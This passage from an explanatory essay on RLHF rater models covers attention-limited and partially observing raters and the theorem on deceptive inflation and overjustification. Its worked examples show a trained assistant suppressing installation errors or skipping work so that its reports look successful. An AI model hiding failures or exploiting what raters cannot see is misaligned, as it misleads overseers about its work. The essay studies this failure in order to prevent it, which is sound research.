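Developers have practical reasons to keep the Boltzmann model, since it is easy to fit and training with it has led language models to produce replies that raters like better. Sun and colleagues argue that developers could assume even less, because a reward model can choose the best reply to a prompt by ranking the replies correctly, whatever the sizes of the gaps between their scores. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict which reply won, and it performed well against the Bradley–Terry model across more than 12,000 experimental runs. If they are right, the exact shape of the noise may not matter for many uses, although the gaps still matter when a policy has to weigh uncertain outcomes.

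Getting the order right still requires the better output to win most of its comparisons. We can reasonably expect this for two short summaries of an article that the rater has read, but not for reports A and B. Lang and colleagues accept that people are not Boltzmann-rational but use the formula as an optimistic assumption. They expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

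## The attention-limited rater: differences that are hard to notice

The Boltzmann formula uses the same β for every comparison, so two faults that matter equally are equally likely to affect the rater's choice. But some faults are much harder to notice than others. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures, for example, were much better at catching swapped digits than errors they could catch only by understanding the rules. An *attention-limited rater* is a model of a person whose choices respond only weakly to differences that are hard to notice.

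The idea comes from economics. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time, information and ability to work out the best option, so they often settle for one that is good enough, which is known as *bounded rationality*. *Rational inattention*, a theory that Christopher Sims developed around 2000, makes part of the idea precise by treating attention as something people direct to where they expect it to be useful.

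### The price of attention

Suppose that raters can now open the full installation log behind each report, but the log is thousands of lines long. Reading more of it improves their chance of picking the better installation and costs effort. A rationally inattentive rater looks just closely enough to maximise

E[true value of the chosen output] − κ · I.

Here I is the average amount of information the rater takes in before choosing, and κ is the penalty per unit of information. The usual measure of I is mutual information, the average reduction in the rater's uncertainty about the facts.

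*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that, in the solution, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal a default plus 1/κ times the gap in value. This is the Boltzmann formula with two changes. The default reflects what the person believed before looking, and the responsiveness to value, 1/κ, depends on how hard the relevant information is to get.

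Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. The employer rarely rejects an outstanding applicant or hires a terrible one, but often makes mistakes about people close to the bar. Higher stakes make the employer more careful. If the employer's initial opinion is strong enough, the employer decides without reading the application, because reading it isn't worth the effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions with plenty of information available. Much professional rating fits that description fairly well.

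### Close differences and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies this to RLHF. In Xing's model,

log-odds of a over b = η + β(G(a) − G(b)).

The default η covers anything that makes the rater favor one output regardless of its value, such as its screen position or formatting. The *attention multiplier* β is zero or positive and can differ between pairs of outputs. Rational inattention motivates the formula but implies it exactly only under special conditions. Xing's results are therefore about the formula itself and hold whether or not raters divide their attention optimally.

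Suppose report A is worth 2, report B is worth 0, and there is no default. If the evidence against B is deep in the log, β might be 0.1. The log-odds are then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the rater prefers A only 55% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.2, a tenth of the true gap.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Better output wins | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
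| Close | 0.2 | 1 | 55% | 0.2 |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.2 |

Xing describes the two rows as "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A mistake about a close pair does little harm, but a mistake about a hidden difference may matter most. Economists noticed this problem by 1960, when a paper by Block and Marschak, quoted in Caplin's *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016), pointed out that a person might waver between two objects because they are almost equally desirable or because their differences are hard to perceive. An observer who sees only the person's choices cannot tell which reason applies.

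The underestimate matters when the learner has to make trade-offs. Suppose raters also value neat formatting at 0.5 and notice it at a glance. The learner infers 0.5 for neatness and 0.2 for avoiding a hidden failure, so it prefers a neat report of a program with a hidden failure to an untidy report of one that mostly works, which would leave the rater 1.5 worse off.

Without a default, the majority still picks the better output, as in the Boltzmann model, but a default can reverse that preference. Suppose clean text pulls raters towards B, so that η = −1 for A over B. With β = 1, the log-odds of A are −1 + 2 = 1, and A wins 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, they are −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and A wins only 31% of the time. The raters have the same values and the same taste for clean text in both cases, but when they barely notice the failure, their taste for clean text outweighs it.

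### When no set of scores fits

Xing's *cycle test* shows when a single score for each output could reproduce the raters' choices. Take three outputs x, y and z, and add up the log-odds of x over y, y over z, and z over x. If each is a difference between two scores, the sum is

(r(x) − r(y)) + (r(y) − r(z)) + (r(z) − r(x)) = 0.

Xing also proves the converse, that if the sum is zero around every loop of comparisons, some set of scores fits perfectly. A constant attention multiplier keeps these sums at zero when there are no defaults, because it only rescales the scores, but multipliers that vary between pairs generally make some of them nonzero.

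Failing the test does not mean that people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that preferences run in a circle only when the part of the data that no scores can fit outweighs the part that they can. Xing's main example has no such circle. Three replies are worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters differ in how easily they notice each difference:

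| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Better reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against middle | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Best against worst | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Middle against worst | 1 | 2 | 88% |

In every pair, most raters prefer the better reply. But if the developers collect equal numbers of each comparison and fit a Bradley–Terry model, the middle reply ranks first, with a score of about 1.11 against 0.98 for the best reply and 0 for the worst. The middle reply scores so high because raters prefer it to the worst reply by a large majority, since the worst reply's fault is obvious when the two are side by side. The best reply's narrow majorities are not enough to correct this. More ratings in the same proportions would make the developers more certain of the wrong order.

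The reward model's ranking depends partly on how often the developers compare each pair of replies. If they compared the best and middle replies three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted order would be correct.

A developer could respond with a more flexible model, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which adds a cyclic component to the usual score. Such a model can predict raters' choices better, but in the example above it would learn only that the best reply beats the worst 60% of the time, not that the gap between them is twice as large as the other gaps.

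The cycle test also misses some serious errors. If attention is constant and raters' defaults favour clean text by the same amount in every comparison, the learner can include that preference in the scores. The scores then fit all the comparisons, but they give reports credit for looking clean.

### Why more labels may not help

Suppose developers know from unlimited data that raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.2. The true quality gap could be 0.2 with full attention, or 2 with an attention multiplier of 0.1. It could also be −2, meaning that B is better, with a multiplier of 0.1 and a default of 0.4 in favour of A. All three explanations predict the same ratings, however many are collected.

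Xing proves this in general. For any values and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion by allowing any way of turning wants into actions, but Xing shows that the ambiguity remains even when raters follow one simple formula. Ruling out defaults would help, since the majority's choice would then be the better output, but we still wouldn't know how much better it is.

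Even a developer who knew β and could rule out defaults would need many labels to find out which output is better. Let δ be the size of the gap. Xing shows that to keep the chance of getting the order wrong below α, the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

For a gap of 2 and an error rate of 5%, any statistical method needs at least 82 labels if the attention multiplier β is 0.1, and about 8,100 if it is 0.01. The requirement grows a hundredfold when β falls to a tenth because the formula squares β. A tool that tripled β would therefore help about as much as collecting nine times as many labels.

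RLHF data fall far short of these requirements, since large-scale training typically uses each comparison only once, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Pooling evidence from similar outputs works poorly if the outputs are similar in ways raters notice but differ in ways they miss.

An even split between raters can also mislead developers about where to collect more data. In the standard model, a comparison that splits raters 50–50 is the most informative one to repeat. But if the split arises because β is near zero, each new label is close to a coin flip and gives almost no information about value.

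### Looking for uneven attention in real votes

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The data covered 57,477 contests among 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

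The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of their total sum of squares. Random variation alone would produce some misfit, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which a single set of scores was correct. The misfit averaged 2.5% in those datasets, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

This is reasonable evidence that one score per chatbot does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates it at about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and it disappeared when the analysis also included rarely compared pairs.

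The link to attention is weaker still. People asked different questions, and one chatbot may be better at poetry and another at code, so pooling their votes could produce the same pattern even if everyone paid full attention, as Xing acknowledges. The misfit was largest for coding questions, as the attention theory predicts, though not significantly so (p = 0.088). It was absent for mathematical questions, which the theory does not easily explain, since mathematical answers can also take effort to check. The sample is also small by current standards. LMArena (2025), the company that ran the site, has published 140,000 newer conversations, and the platform, now called Arena, had gathered over 82 million votes by June 2026 (Arena, 2026).

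Laboratory tasks with known values give clearer evidence that responsiveness varies. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most responsive person's choices tracked the true difference six times as strongly as the least responsive person's. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, told participants what each attribute of an option was worth to them, so the correct choices were known. Participants reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Reminding them of the value of one attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. A person's attention multipliers can therefore change, and a rater's instructions may change them.

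The bars experiment also suggests a way to separate the size of a quality gap from the rater's attention. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets do not yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort. Response times may help less with hidden faults. A rater who never opens the log can decide as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference, and the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

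### People who act on false beliefs

Weak attention alone cannot explain a rater who confidently picks the worse report. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that considers another explanation, that the person is mistaken about the facts.

Evans and colleagues used a small map of restaurants on which someone takes a long route past the Noodle Shop, which is closed, and ends up at the Vegetarian Cafe. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge must treat the route as noise or find some other reason for it. Their learner also considers the possibility that the person wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. If the person probably believed that, the walk is evidence that they like noodles, but if they knew the shop was closed, it isn't evidence for or against that.

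The method is Bayesian. The learner starts with a range of hypothetical people, each with certain values, beliefs, planning habits and a level of randomness in their choices. It then gives more weight to those who were likely to take the observed route. When Evans and colleagues asked 71 participants to explain one of two such walks, most of the explanations were ones the learner could represent, and false beliefs were among the most common explanations.

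Planning habits can also make people's choices differ from what they value. In another test, a person went to a donut shop twice and to the cafe once. The learner gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe and gave in to temptation the other two times, and only 54% of 50 participants agreed. Agreement with participants does not show that the learner's inferences were right, because nobody knew what the imaginary walkers really wanted.

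Evans and colleagues' model and Xing's model explain different mistakes. In Evans and colleagues' restaurant model, a false belief can make someone walk confidently in the wrong direction, but a single noise setting applies to all of their choices. In Xing's model, responsiveness varies from one comparison to the next, but beliefs appear only indirectly, as part of the default. A learner using Xing's formula could record that raters lean towards clean reports, but it could not work out that they do so because they expect these reports to be true, or predict that they would stop if they learned otherwise.

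### Knowing that attention is limited

Rational inattention assumes that people know their own limits. They may miss a particular fault, but they know they have not looked closely and can estimate how much they would gain by reading more closely. A rater with limited attention who is aware of it in this way could tell the developers which ratings to distrust. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, make a similar distinction between people who ignore information because using it takes effort and people who ignore it because they have mistaken beliefs about the world.

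The theory's own mathematics shows how the wrong picture can keep people from looking. Suppose a rater compares report A, worth 2, with a clean-looking report that is worth 3 if it is honest and 0 if it hides a failure. The rater gives a hidden failure probability p. Under the solution that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, the rater should pick the clean-looking report without opening the log at all if

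(1 − p) · e^(−1/κ) + p · e^(2/κ) ≤ 1.

The exponents contain the rater's gain from switching to A, which is −1 if the clean report is honest and 2 if it is not. With κ = 1, the condition holds whenever p is below about 9%. If 17% of clean reports actually have hidden failures, a calibrated rater will read at least some of the log. A rater who still believes the figure is 5% will read none of it and will have no reason to think anything is wrong.

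*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies how such mistakes survive. In one example, a patient takes a useless cold medicine and is sure that colds last a long time without it. The patient carefully tracks recoveries with the medicine but sees no point in tracking recoveries without it, which would reveal the mistake. The error can last indefinitely even though the evidence is freely available. People are more likely to discover a mistake when uncertainty gives them some other reason to collect the relevant evidence.

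Real people are probably partly aware of the limits of their attention. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, that offered aids such as reminders, a planning tool or an easier version of the task. Demand for these aids rose when accuracy or completion paid more, so people had some idea that their attention was limited. But demand rose less than it would have if they had judged their attention correctly, and experience and feedback did not reliably fix this.

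Making the log easier to read would help some raters more than others. If a better search tool halved κ to 0.5, the threshold for looking would fall from 9% to about 1.6%. The rater who believes that 5% of clean reports hide a failure would then start checking the log. A rater who believes only 1% do still would not, and one who has never thought of suppressed errors would see no reason to open the log even if reading it took no effort.

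## The partially observing rater: judging by a belief about what is hidden

A rater who never opens the installation log can judge a clean report only by guessing what happened on the machine. Lang and colleagues include this guess in their model of the rater. Their *partially observing rater* sees part of what happened, holds a belief about the rest, and tends to pick the output that looks better given that belief.

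### From what the rater sees to what the rater picks

The model distinguishes what happened from what the rater sees. What happened is a sequence of states s, which for an installation includes every command and error. An observation function O maps s to an observation O(s), such as the finished report. Different sequences can produce the same observation, as with reports B and C.

On seeing an observation o, the rater gives each sequence s a probability b(s | o) of being what really happened. The *apparent value* of the observation is the true value that the rater expects under those probabilities:

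apparent value of o = Σ b(s | o) · G(s), summed over every possible sequence s.

A clean report is worth 3 if it is honest and 0 if it hides a failure. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, the report has an apparent value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The rater's choices then follow the Boltzmann formula, with apparent value in place of true value:

P(o₁ over o₂) = σ(β(apparent value of o₁ − apparent value of o₂)).

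A rater who sees everything is certain of what happened. Apparent value then equals true value, and the formula describes an ordinary Boltzmann-rational rater.

Lang and colleagues describe an ideal rater who starts with a prior over how the assistant might behave and updates it by Bayes' rule, but their main results hold for any belief whose probabilities add up to 1, even a careless or absurd one. They assume that the rater averages over all the possibilities, which they accept is unrealistic because nobody pictures every state a computer might have passed through. Lang and Forré instead let the rater hold beliefs about a few features that matter, such as whether the program works. Their version also covers raters who see everything but lack the competence to judge it.

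### Why ordinary RLHF maximises apparent value

Developers who use ordinary RLHF assume that choices depend on true value, so they treat the log-odds of a choice, divided by β, as a gap in true value. But a partially observing rater's choices depend on apparent value, so the same calculation gives

inferred gap = apparent value of O(s₁) − apparent value of O(s₂).

The reward model therefore learns apparent value, up to a constant, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize average apparent value. More comparisons make the estimate of apparent value more precise but no closer to true value. The derivation requires a reward model that can score a whole sequence at once, as a chatbot's reward model scores a whole reply. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which relies on the same choices.

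Nothing in the ratings shows this. Apparent value is a single score for each output, so a partially observing rater's choices pass Xing's cycle test, and a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them exactly.

### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Apparent value can miss true value in either direction. Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

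underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value).

A rater who believes there is a 10% chance of hidden failure overestimates report B by 2.7 and underestimates report C by 0.3. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the average overestimation and underestimation across everything a policy π does. Let J(π) be the policy's average true value and J_obs(π) its average apparent value.

Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true value. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the policy more than the reference (higher E⁺), and it looks better to them (higher J_obs). In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy less than the reference (lower E⁻), but its true value is lower (lower J).

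Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because informing the rater is normally good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If they spend the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the advisor learns more about it, but the meeting achieves less.

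### The theorem

Lang and colleagues prove that if ordinary RLHF produces a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not also look best to the rater.

For any single sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, because a rater cannot overestimate and underestimate the same thing. So

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

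This holds for every sequence, so it also holds on average:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Suppose a new policy looks better than the reference policy but is worse, so its J_obs is higher and its J is lower. The left-hand side is then larger for the new policy, so the right-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. If E⁺ is higher, this is a case of deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. If E⁻ is lower, it is a case of overjustification, because J is also lower.

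RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is not the best one, it looks better to the rater than the best policy does, even though it is worse.

The theorem does little more than sort RLHF's failures into two kinds. It does not show how often RLHF fails or which kind of failure to expect. To predict either, we need to know what the rater can see and what they believe.

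### Hidden error messages

Lang and colleagues work out the answer for two small installation tasks. In the first, an assistant has installed graphics drivers. It can stop there, install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers, or install CUDA using a command that also suppresses error messages. The rater reads a log of what the commands printed.

A successful CUDA installation leaves a message in the log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. If the installation fails and the assistant has suppressed the error, the log mentions only the drivers, as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing them. Let p be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a successful installation 11 and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the rater would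 mind the concealment if they knew of it.

Suppose that the installation works half the time and that r = 1.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value if p = 0.5 | Apparent value if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At p = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, since the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. At p = 0.9, it selects the best policy. The switch comes where an ambiguous log looks exactly as bad as a visible failure:

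1 − p(5 + r) = −4, or p = 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 0.83. A rater who thinks a short log is as likely as not to hide a failure is hardly naive, but the assistant still does better by hiding errors, because the rater much prefers the other explanation, that the assistant never tried, to an admitted failure. The threshold falls as r, the rater's dislike of concealment, grows. It is 0.5 at r = 5, while at r = 0 the assistant does better by hiding errors at every p below 1.

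Suspicion does not always lead to the right policy. If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, while a normal attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But the log is always short when the assistant stops, and a rater with p = 0.9 still gives a short log an apparent value of −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the normal attempt, which will probably fail, but visibly. This is overjustification, because the assistant does something harmful on average to avoid being suspected of hiding a failure.

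No value of p makes the right policy look best here. If the installation fails, hiding errors produces the same short log as stopping, and if it works, the rater sees a success. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping as long as there is any chance of success, however small.

### Verbose logs

In the second task, the assistant has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing and a failed one prints an error. The assistant can also turn on verbose logging, which prints a long record that the rater would rather not read. If the log shows only the Python installation, the assistant may have installed NumPy without verbose logging or never tried to install it.

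If stopping after Python counts as 0, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r and a failure −1. When the installation works half the time and r = 1, installing quietly is worth 2 on average and installing verbosely 1.5. The rater's trust, t, is the probability they give to a quiet success when the log mentions only Python.

With t = 0.9, stopping has an apparent value of 4.5, because the rater gives the assistant credit for work it did not do. RLHF selects the policy that stops. It counts as deceptive inflation because E⁺ rises from 0 to 4.5, and also as overjustification because E⁻ falls from 0.25 to 0 while true value falls. With t = 0.1, stopping looks worth only 0.5, and RLHF selects verbose logging, giving up 0.5 in true value to prove that the installation worked. If w is the chance of success, the switch comes at

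t = (w(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 0.3 for these numbers.

Installing quietly is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it. A successful quiet installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a failed one leaves an error, so stopping looks better to the rater than installing quietly, however much the rater trusts the assistant. RLHF therefore produces an assistant that stops without installing if the rater trusts it, and one that leaves an unwanted log if the rater does not.

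Lang and colleagues also checked these thresholds in simulation. They fitted a reward model to the exact choice probabilities of a synthetic rater, computed the policy that scored best on it, and repeated this for different penalties and beliefs. In the first task, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the second, there were four exceptions, where the policy chose verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop. The synthetic rater was built to follow the model, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about people.

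A policy can gain in the same way from events it does not control, by changing what the rater concludes about them. In another of their examples, chance decides whether an episode starts well or badly. After a very bad start, the policy gives up some value to move to a state that leaves the rater unsure how the episode began. After a very good start, it gives up value to take a detour that shows the rater how the episode began.

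### Reports A, B and C again

Whatever the rater believes, Reports B and C have the same apparent value, 3(1 − p), where p is again the probability that a clean report hides a failure. Report A's true and apparent values are both 2. With β = 1, the rater's choices are as follows.

| p | Apparent value of B and C | A beats B, and A beats C | Overestimation of B | Underestimation of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
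| 0 | 3 | 27% | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 33% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An unaware rater with p = 0 picks A, a working program with one missing feature, over B, a concealed failure, 27% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational rater picks A 88% of the time.

Calibration does not correct this. If one clean report in five hides a failure, a rater with p = 0.2 has an accurate belief but still picks B over A 60% of the time. Above p = 1/3, most raters correctly prefer A to B, but they also prefer A to C, so training penalises flawless work because raters suspect a hidden failure. The correct order is C, A, B, and no value of p produces it. As p rises, the rater overestimates B less and underestimates C more, by the same amount.

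Suppose an assistant can deliver A every time, deliver B every time, or make an honest attempt that produces C nine times in ten and A otherwise. The honest attempt is the best option, worth 2.9 on average. If clean reports score higher than A, B scores higher than the honest attempt, because faking a success produces a clean report every time. If A scores higher than clean reports, always delivering A scores highest. If the scores are equal, all three options score the same.

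Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to answer the objection that their result depends on the Boltzmann formula. They let the rater choose between observations in any way. Even then, a rater who cannot tell B from C cannot give ratings that make ordinary RLHF teach the honest attempt.

### A rater who knows the policy

In one exceptional case, a rater who sees very little can still give feedback that is right on average. If the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, then J_obs equals J for every policy. Such a rater could judge a policy correctly without observing anything, by calculating its average performance.

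Suppose that one clean report in five hides a failure and that the rater knows this. The rater overestimates each B by 2.4 and underestimates each C by 0.6. B makes up a fifth of the clean reports and C four fifths, so the overestimates and underestimates each contribute 0.48 to the average and cancel. If the policy starts to hide failures behind half of its clean reports, and the rater knows this too, the apparent value of a clean report falls from 2.4 to 1.5, as the average true value does, so the policy no longer benefits from concealment.

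Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, reach a similar conclusion about a person working with an AI assistant that can withhold information. A person who knows the assistant's policy will be less certain about the world when the assistant withholds something, but their beliefs stay calibrated. The person doesn't need to know the exact policy if they have a calibrated prior over the possible ones. If the assistant changes between rounds, the person also needs to know the rule by which it changes.

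Emmons and colleagues contrast this person with one who "observes naively", acting as if nobody had interfered with what they see. Someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and assumes the temperature is 37 degrees observes naively. An unaware rater treats a clean report in much the same way.

Few real raters could meet the conditions for the exception, and Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, so p would have to change with it, but ordinary RLHF fits the reward model to ratings that people have already given. The result also concerns a policy's average value. Even the ideal rater rates B and C the same when they come up in a comparison, so a reward model fitted to those ratings will score them equally.

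### Deception without intent

Whether "deceptive" is the right word depends on what deception requires. Lang and colleagues use Park and colleagues' definition, under which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also sets intentions aside and looks at whether a system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. On the standard philosophical view, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes it, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, so misleading them by accident doesn't count. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the truth.

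The policy that hides CUDA errors fits the first two definitions but need not fit the others. In the simulations, the policy was only a rule giving an action for each of a few states, with no representation of what the rater believes. The rater's false belief still helps explain the policy's behaviour, because RLHF stops producing a policy that hides errors if p rises above the threshold before training. Training responds to the false belief even though the finished policy does not intend to cause it.

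Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers a way to separate these questions. A system might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade without admitting it, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the system favours misleading anyone. Better evidence of a deceptive mechanism would be a preference for false statements that grows when misleading the listener brings an advantage. Even then, the strategy might have come from the training data or the prompt. Shkolnikov considers the broad definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining why a model behaved as it did.

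That seems the right way to read deceptive inflation. It is a harm to the rater that developers have good reason to prevent, whether or not the model intends anything. But finding it in a trained model would not show that the model was scheming.

The label is sometimes awkward even as a description of behaviour. The assistant that stops after installing Python hides nothing, and the log fails to reveal the missing NumPy installation only because successful ones produce no output. We might call an employee who did this lazy rather than deceptive. Withholding information is not always a bad sign either. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps must sometimes withhold information, for instance because its choice of what to show conveys something more important. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and makes more mistakes when given complete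 information, the assistant may also do better by hiding some of it to make the decision easier.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. This would fail if each rater read a random excerpt of the log. Suppose that half of the excerpts make one output look 4 points better than another, and the other half make them look equal. With β = 1, raters pick the first output 98% of the time after reading the first kind of excerpt and 50% of the time after reading the second, or 74% overall. A learner that does not know which excerpt each rater read would infer a gap of about 1.05, although the average gap in apparent value is 2.

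When observations are random, ordinary RLHF no longer maximises average apparent value exactly, so the theorem does not apply. The equation that links the two errors to J_obs and J still holds, because it needs no assumption about how observations arise. The outcome of training is therefore harder to predict, but the rater's mistakes are no less important.

The theorem also applies to real training, even though it compares a truly best policy with one that looks best, and real training reaches neither. Its proof requires only that one policy looks better than the other but is worse, so the two policies can be a model before and after training. If training raised the model's average apparent value and lowered its average true value, it must have caused deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

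If training raises both, the theorem does not apply, and raters may still become more mistaken. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, suppose a model starts by stopping after the drivers and ends by hiding errors. Its true value rises from 1 to 3, and its overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. The model is more useful than when it started but less useful than the best policy, and it shows deceptive inflation relative to both.

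For the same reason, the size of the raters' error does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF selects the truly best action although raters overestimate it, and others in which it selects an inferior action that raters underestimate. An inferior action can win when raters cannot tell the best action from a disastrous one, so RLHF selects a mediocre action that they can recognise as safe.

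### Comparing the raters

The attention-limited rater and the partially observing rater can produce identical data. In Xing's formula, a rater who cannot see a difference has an attention multiplier of zero, and their belief about clean reports appears as a default. With p = 0.1, for example, the log-odds of A over B are −0.7, which a learner could record as a default without referring to beliefs. However, making the evidence easier to notice may help an attention-limited rater, while a partially observing rater needs evidence that is missing from what they see. Learning how often clean reports hide failures will change the partially observing rater's p but will not help them tell B from C.

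In the table, an aware rater is one who is calibrated about hidden failures.

| Rater | What an error means | What more data does | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A random slip, most likely when the outputs are close in value | Averages out the slips and reveals the gaps in true value | To produce the outputs with the highest true value |
| Attention-limited | The rater barely noticed a difference, or a default outweighed it | Fixes the choice probabilities but cannot separate value from attention and defaults | To favour qualities that are easy to notice and neglect those that are hard to notice |
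| Partially observing, aware | A reasonable bet that went wrong | Makes the estimate of apparent value more precise | To hide failures if clean reports still look better than disclosed problems, and otherwise to avoid clean reports or pay to prove success |
| Partially observing, unaware | The rater took a hidden failure for a success | Makes developers more confident in an inflated value | To produce whatever looks like success, including hidden failures |

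## Can a correct model of the rater recover what they value?

When a rater sees only part of what happened, ordinary RLHF goes wrong because it treats how good the behavior looks to the rater as how good it is. If developers knew what the rater believed about the unseen parts, the learner could account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the rater's values such a learner could recover, given unlimited ratings and an exact description of the rater's beliefs. In some tasks it could recover all of them, but in others it could not even learn whether hiding errors is good or bad.

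### What the ratings leave open

Take the three reports again, and suppose the learner knows that the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure behind a clean report at 10%. The learner can read the installation logs, so it can tell report B from report C. From the ratings it works out that a clean report looks 0.7 better than report A. If A is worth 2, then

0.9 × value of C + 0.1 × value of B = 2.7.

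This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, 3 for C and 0 for B, satisfy it, but so do 2 for C and 9 for B. A learner that settled on the second pair would train the assistant to hide failures, and no further rating from this rater would contradict those values.

The *ambiguity* is the set of differences between possible sets of values that ratings could not reveal, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that two sets of values fit the same ratings if and only if they differ by a constant plus a pattern of gains and losses that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. In the example, the pattern subtracts 1 from C and adds 9 to B. The rater gives C a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, so the average change is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.

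In symbols, let G be the list of true values, one for each sequence of events. Let M be a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each thing the rater might see and, along the row, the probability they would give to each sequence. Multiplying the two gives M·G, the list of apparent values. The ratings fix M·G up to a constant, because the learner can solve the Boltzmann formula for every gap. Another list of values G̃ therefore fits the ratings if and only if

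G̃ = G + G′ + c, where M·G′ = 0 and some reward function could produce G′.

The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best, but G′ can. G′ lies in ker M ∩ im Γ, where ker M contains the patterns that cancel out and im Γ contains the lists of returns that come from adding up rewards for individual states.

The condition about rewards can help in tasks with several steps, because sequences that pass through the same states have related values. It does not help when the learner scores each output as a single unit, such as a chatbot's whole reply. Some ambiguity then remains whenever two outputs look identical to the rater.

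### A task where the ambiguity vanishes

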